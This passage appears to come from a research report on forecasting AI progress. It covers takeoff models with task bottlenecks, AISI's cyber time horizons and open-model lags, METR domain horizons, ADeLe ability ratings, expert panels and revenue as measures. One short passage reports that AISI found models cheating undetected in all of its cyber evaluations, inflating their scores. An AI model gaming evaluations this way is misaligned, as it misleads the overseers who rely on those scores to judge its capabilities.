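Here xᵢ is the amount of work done on task i, and ρ sets how well tasks can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes and output is an ordinary average. *GATE* uses only values below zero, where extra work on one task raises output less and less unless work on the others also increases.

Suppose ρ is −1 and every task starts with one unit of work. AI then supplies 100 units on each task it can automate. With 90% of tasks automated, output is:

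1 / (0.9/100 + 0.1/1) = 9.2

An ordinary average would give 90.1. Even unlimited AI work on the automated tasks couldn't raise output above 10, because the other 10% of tasks limit it.

The result also depends on what happens to the people whose tasks AI takes over. *GATE* lets users choose between two extremes, in which displaced workers either stop working or spread out over the tasks that remain:

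| Share of tasks automated | Output if displaced workers stop working | Output if they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 53 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

If 90% of tasks are automated and all the displaced workers are reassigned, each remaining task has ten times as many people as before, so the bottleneck is much weaker. In practice, the outcome would fall somewhere between full reassignment and none, since a translator can't quickly become an electrician.

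In the earlier example, a task with slowly improving algorithms crossed its threshold after 3.4 years instead of 2.6. If a tenth of tasks were like this and the rest crossed on time, output would spend about ten months at 9 or 53 times its starting level, depending on the workers, before it could reach 100 times. A model that used the average rate of progress for every task would miss this delay and predict full automation too early.

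Research has bottlenecks of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training a model requires two processes, and the total compute is the sum of what each uses. If each uses half the compute and AI makes the second ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55% and overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. Overall efficiency can never more than double unless the first process improves too. They call the result a "growth spurt" because progress speeds up and then stalls.

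AI also can't eliminate the need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If researchers need more chips to test more ideas, the supply of chips will limit even a more capable AI. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

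Unevenness can also speed up full automation. In Davidson's model, if the difficulty of full automation stays fixed, a wider gap means AI can do the easiest 20% of tasks sooner. It then starts helping with research earlier, and investors put in more money. He finds that shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by three years. AI with very uneven abilities could therefore have a longer takeoff but reach full automation sooner, provided the tasks it learns first are useful for research.

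### Why modellers keep one variable

Modellers mostly defend the single variable on practical grounds. *GATE* treats effective compute as a "sufficient statistic" for capability, meaning that the rest of the model needs no other information about capability. It justifies this with scaling laws, which predict an AI system's performance from its training compute, and with the claim that few other factors predict AI progress as well as compute does. Using one variable also makes the model tractable enough to simulate decades of investment and growth. Users can replace the formula for automation with any other function of effective compute.

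Another defence is that modellers can test how much their assumptions matter. Davidson's simulations vary the size of the gap by factors of thousands, along with many other inputs. He then widened the model's forecast using his own judgement, mainly to account for sudden breakthroughs and for delays in training and using new systems. His final forecast gives a 10% chance that takeoff lasts more than 20 years, while the model gives a 10% chance that it lasts more than 12.5 years.

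Such tests show how uncertain a forecast is if the model's structure is right. They can't show what would happen if two tasks switched order, because every simulation keeps the tasks in the same order. *GATE* warns that varying its parameters can't fully address its structural limitations. Its tasks differ only in complexity, so it can't distinguish mental work from physical work, where AI has progressed much more slowly. It also leaves out data, and a lack of data could hold back the automation of some tasks even with plenty of computing power.

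Davidson discusses the problem most directly in his post on AI takeoff. Some evidence for a narrow gap comes from comparing chimpanzees with humans, or people's brain sizes with their IQs. He objects that these comparisons treat intelligence as one-dimensional and so ignore AI's large advantages at particular tasks, such as those that reward memorisation or have plenty of training data. He notes that his own one-dimensional model of takeoff speeds predicts a faster takeoff. He also reports that language models seemed likely to master some benchmarks with 10,000 times less training compute than others, and expects tasks across the economy to vary even more.

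A modeller can respond by widening the gap. This is a reasonable correction if every developer's AI has the same strengths, but it isn't enough if developers can change the order of the thresholds by shifting spending from one ability to another.

### A model with two kinds of capability

Cunningham and colleagues go further and split capability into "narrow" capability, which AI needs to improve its own algorithms, and "broad" capability, which determines how much it contributes to the economy. The feedback loop runs only through narrow capability, so AI could become better at AI research at an accelerating rate while its usefulness elsewhere grew at an ordinary pace.

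Whether broad capability accelerates as well depends on how much of each algorithmic improvement carries over to it, and on whether that amount changes. The condition is:

strength of the narrow loop + change in carry-over > 1

The first term adds up all the ways better algorithms help find further ones. The second is the percentage change in the carry-over when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Suppose the first term, the strength of the narrow loop, is 1.2, which is enough to keep algorithmic progress accelerating. If the carry-over stays the same, broad capability accelerates too. But if the carry-over falls by 0.3% for every 1% improvement in algorithms, the sum is 0.9, and broad capability doesn't accelerate by itself.

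The carry-over could fall if further progress in ordinary jobs required data that developers don't have. Research on algorithms is less likely to have this problem, since a computer can often check whether a new algorithm works. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capability is more likely in the near term, mostly affecting software, mathematics and similar fields. They say it could spread later, for example if AI discovered a way for models to learn new work from far fewer examples.

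Economic evidence is consistent with a gap between the two capabilities but doesn't prove one. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Slow adoption could explain this equally well, because a firm gets no benefit from a capable model it isn't using.

A second variable also needs its own data. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the version with one capability, using the ECI, whose benchmarks lean towards mathematics and coding. If narrow and broad capability are in fact separate, they have mostly measured narrow capability. That suits a question about AI research, but a forecast of economic growth would need a separate measure of broad capability and an estimate of how it responds to better algorithms. *GATE* keeps a single index for a similar reason, judging that researchers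 understand too little about how cheaper training relates to new abilities to model them as separate dimensions.

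## Can AI progress be forecast without a general index?

Takeoff modellers keep a single capability variable partly because they lack the data to add a second. Other forecasters don't use one. Some extend a trend in one field, some rate the demands of individual tasks, and others ask experts or track revenue. If these methods work, the claim that forecasting needs a general index is too strong, unless their users end up assuming general capability anyway.

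### A trend for hacking alone

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests leading models, measures how long a hacking task they can complete on their own. Its "narrow" cyber tasks ask a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines a task's length as the time a cyber expert would take to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It calculates the task length at which a model limited to 2.5 million tokens per task succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

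In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. The difference matters to anyone planning defences:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to go from 16 minutes to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 3.3 years |
| 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 1.9 years |

Both estimates soon proved too slow. In April 2026, two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes their gains as among the largest jumps in cyber capability since AISI began testing, and says they prompted international warnings.

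The general index showed little of this. GPT-5.5 Pro, the version in Epoch AI's table, beat Ho and colleagues' ECI forecast by only 2.4 points, or about two months of ordinary progress. The cyber tests gave officials a reason to change plans that spring, which the ECI alone would not have done.

The size of the jump is uncertain because the two models could already solve nearly all of the hardest tasks in the tests. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without harder tasks, AISI can't tell where the models would start to fail, or whether a new and faster trend has begun.

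Other evidence suggests that the jump was real. AISI also runs "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model must link many steps into a complete attack. One range has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete AISI's other range.

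The cyber trend, though, was no better than the general index for forecasting the jump, which appeared in the trend only after AISI had tested the two models. The previous autumn, the cyber trend had probably been a worse guide than the index. Ho and colleagues forecast a rise of 13 ECI points a year. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, METR's software horizon doubles with about every 5 points, so their forecast implies a doubling every 4.6 months. An official who assumed in November 2025 that hacking would keep pace with software would have come much closer to AISI's February estimate than AISI's own estimate of 8 months did.

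Part of the explanation may be that a single field offers little data. AISI fitted its trends to only a few models, and to fewer in November than in February. The February figure is fairly stable, since leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The research firm Lyptus ran a separate study with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus estimates a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019.

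### Choices inside a single field

Restricting the forecast to hacking avoids the argument over how to weigh coding against vision, but the trend still depends on how people measure it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks take more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest ones first, and newer models gain more from a higher limit.

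The budget limit affects the measured speed of progress as well as the measured level. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which would shorten a horizon's doubling time from 4.7 months to 2.9 months. Neither rate holds for hacking in general, so a defender would want the one measured at the budget closest to an attacker's.

AISI's hacking tasks cover reverse engineering, web exploitation and other specialities, and AISI averages over them, so a cyber horizon is also an index. It relies on the same S-shaped curve and the same assumption that models rank in roughly the same order from task to task, but the order has to hold across far fewer kinds of task. In its work on larger budgets, which also covers software and mathematics, AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test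 suite.

Neither kind of index can correct for undetected cheating. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and when a model cheats unnoticed, its score overstates its hacking skill.

### How far behind are open models?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it or monitor how people use it. Defenders want to know how soon an open model will match the best closed ones, because that is how long they have to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

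AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by ordering the models and comparing their release dates. On the narrow tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months. On the cyber ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks, but on the 32-step range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

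So the lag differs even between two kinds of hacking test, and AISI warns against inferring anything from it about other capabilities. A forecaster who took "four months behind" as a fact about open models in general would be making the mistake that critics of general indices complain about, but with a specific measure. Conversely, if the ECI showed open models three months behind overall, a defender still wouldn't know how long those models will take to match Mythos Preview at hacking. AISI's figures don't answer this either, since they come from comparisons with models that preceded the April jump.

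### Do other fields follow the same curve?

If every field had its own reliable trend, forecasters could manage with a collection of them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tries to build such a collection from nine existing benchmarks. Most publish only an overall score, so METR had to work backwards. It used the same curve as for its software tasks, with an allowance for guessing:

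P = c + (1 − c) × σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here c is the chance of guessing the right answer, t is how long the task takes a person and h is the model's horizon. The slope β measures how much harder a task gets when t doubles. Where METR had only an overall score, it assumed the average slope from its software tasks, about 0.6, and searched for the h that would produce that score. With that slope and no guessing, a model should complete 77% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 23% of tasks four times as long as its horizon.

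| Field | Horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through a screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured by a different method | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none |

In the last row, the method itself fails. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of its ability. METR suspects that a question about a long video needs no more steps than one about a short video. It found a similar failure with freelance programming jobs, whose price didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do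 them.

The table also shows why a field's own rate of progress matters. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind. Computer use would reach the other group's level in about two years if its horizon doubled every four months, but it would take more than nine years at the pace of self-driving.

METR suggests that even fields where AI can replace people for only seconds or minutes may reach horizons of days or weeks within five years. To grow from one minute to an eight-hour day in five years, a horizon has to double at least once every 6.7 months. At the self-driving rate, it would reach only eight minutes. METR is therefore assuming that horizons in untested fields will grow more like those in software than those in driving, which is a weak form of the general capability construct. METR admits that its evidence is skewed towards fields that suit AI. Management and nursing, the two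 most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in these benchmarks, and researchers may write benchmarks mainly for fields where they expect progress soon.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The date of full automation depends on the tasks where AI improves most slowly, so it can't be forecast from trends in the fastest fields.

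### Rating what each task demands

A trend in one field still treats that field as one thing. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, go down to single questions. Their method, ADeLe, works like this:

1. A written rubric for each of 18 scales describes levels from 0 (the question doesn't need this at all) to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves.
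2. A language model applies the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved in her absence might rate 4 on understanding other minds and 0 on quantitative reasoning.
3. An AI model answers the questions. Its ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level.
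4. A prediction program, trained separately for each model, learns how the ratings relate to that model's successes and failures. Besides the 18 scales, it uses a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. It can then estimate the chance of success on a question the model has never seen.

Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would expect the model to fail because its second ability is too low, and its strength on the third doesn't make up for that. An average of the four abilities wouldn't show which one was too low.

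Researchers tested ADeLe on 15 models. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a question the model got right received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question, because that ranks no question above another. The researchers also compared ADeLe with two programs that make predictions from the text of the question. One uses standard numerical summaries of the words, and the other is a language model trained for the task.

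| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Word summaries | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | fell sharply | fell sharply |

The advantage of the ratings appears when the questions are unfamiliar, which is also when a forecaster most needs help. Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives a higher figure, about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This is probably the AUROC rather than the share of predictions that were right, since the paper reports AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models. The paper's figures are also for familiar tasks, not new ones.

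The comparison also doesn't show that forecasters need all 18 scales, since Zhou and colleagues report that six predict nearly as well. The relevant baseline would be a single overall difficulty rating for each question, made from the same rubrics, and neither of the two text-based programs uses one.

The ADeLe Team argues that the ECI has limited predictive power because it has only one dimension, and that its scale is unstable because it depends on which models and benchmarks are in the sample. The second criticism is stronger, because ADeLe's rubrics stay the same when someone adds a benchmark, so a model's level changes only if its own results change. Models can be jagged and still have only one to three underlying capabilities, though the team considers these claims inconsistent. Models that share the same weaknesses can still rank in the same order across benchmarks.

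ADeLe predicts how a known model will do on a new question. A model that doesn't exist yet has no ability profile, so a forecaster would have to extend 18 separate trends into the future and then match the result to the task. The 15 models provide little data for fitting those trends. Predictions for reasoning models also lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks, where their AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. ADeLe is also running out of questions that are hard enough for newer models. OpenAI's o1 already got 84% of the questions right, and the ADeLe Team says that much more powerful models and agents have come out since it built the first version.

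If someone extended the 18 trends, they might find that most rise together. A single number would then be almost as useful as the profile for forecasting, and the profile would matter mainly for deciding which tasks to trust a model with.

### Asking people about named results

Forecasters can also ask people how likely a particular result is by a particular date, instead of using a scale. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with panels of specialists and of "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. The answers are probabilities, so anyone can later check them against what happened without agreeing on a unit of capability.

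Forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also forecast the best scores on three benchmarks for mid-2025. The specialists gave the actual results probabilities between 21% and 44%, and the superforecasters gave them between 7% and 20%.

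One unexpected development, such as the arrival of reasoning models, could have caused all four misses, so they aren't independent failures. But all four were underestimates of progress. A user of such forecasts could shift them towards faster progress, at the risk of overcorrecting if progress slows.

Forecasting panels can address questions that no benchmark covers, such as whether a government will act or a product will sell, but they can't show their reasoning in a form that others can rerun. A panellist who expects a model to win a gold medal in mathematics because models are "getting smarter" is informally relying on the idea of general capability, with no fitted curve in which others could see that assumption.

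Some organisers openly bring back a general index. In a comment under *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the founder of a company called Q16 describes a quarterly panel that answers concrete questions about what has changed in AI. The company then combines the answers into one number from 0 to 1, which represents the panel's confidence that AI is close to a defined threshold. The founder grants that the threshold's definition has the same weakness as other measures of capability.

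### Following the money

Lewis thinks economic indicators are "perhaps the least-bad summary" of AI progress. Everyone would care if unemployment doubled, but people would have to ask whether an ECI of 300 mattered. The amount customers pay for an upgrade shows what the difference is worth to them, though not how much more capable the new model is. Revenue from law, coding and customer service can also be added up in dollars, without assuming that a single ability underlies all three.

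One of Lewis's own objections is that use can lag behind capability or move separately from it. During 2025 and 2026, time horizons rose from about one hour to about five, while the effect of AI on software engineers' productivity in METR's studies went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. He thinks AI agents have transformed programming, yet the horizon trend shows no break when that happened. Perhaps earlier models were already good enough, and products and habits took time to catch up. If so, revenue reflects the change late and is a poor early warning.

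Revenue is also price times quantity, and competition affects the price. In an extreme case from AISI's cost figures, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices, on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. If customers moved all of that work to the cheaper model, the revenue from it would fall by 98% even though AI was doing the same work. A forecaster therefore has to measure what buyers get separately from what they pay, as with the price indices for AI.

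Subsidies, by contrast, can inflate sales growth, because a developer that sells below cost to win customers can grow quickly only while investors fund its losses. Some of the demand also comes from AI companies that finance one another.

Revenue has a clear unit, but extrapolating it is no safer than extrapolating an index. A reader of Lewis's essay calls revenue "a pretty nice number" but points out that, on trend, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years. That forecast is absurd, so someone has to judge when growth will slow, which the revenue curve alone doesn't show.

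Revenue also does not measure danger. If a developer kept a model off the market because it was too good at hacking, the model would earn nothing, but officials would still need to know what it could do.

### Which questions can be made specific?

Many forecasts that people make with a general index have a specific version:

| Question | What can answer it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| When could AI carry out a day-long hacking task? | a cyber time horizon | the recent trend and the token limit stay relevant |
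| How long until open models match today's best at hacking? | the lag on cyber tests | the next lag resembles the last ones |
| Will a model we have already tested manage this task? | ADeLe ratings | the task resembles those in the training data |
| Will AI achieve a named result by 2028? | an expert panel | the panel's past bias is known |
| How much will AI companies earn next year? | past revenue | prices and competition change gradually |

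None of the assumptions in the last column is safe, but none requires a single ability behind all AI performance.

Questions about overall progress are harder to restate. A forecaster asked whether AI is improving faster than it did in 2023 can answer separately for hacking, mathematics and driving. If the answers differ, combining them requires weighting each field, and choosing the weights means building an index.

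The same goes for benchmarks that nobody has written yet. They have no past scores to extend and no questions for ADeLe to rate, so a forecaster has to assume that what today's tests measure will carry over to the new ones. A cyber scale may be enough to forecast results on a future hacking test. But someone who wants to know how the models of 2030 will do on the tests used then doesn't know which subjects those tests will cover, and has to rely on something that most subjects share.

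A general index can at best show which models will do better on a test. Their scores also depend on how hard the designers make the test. GPT-6 Astra stood at about 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when it scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, and forecasting its ECI value perfectly would not have been enough to predict that score.
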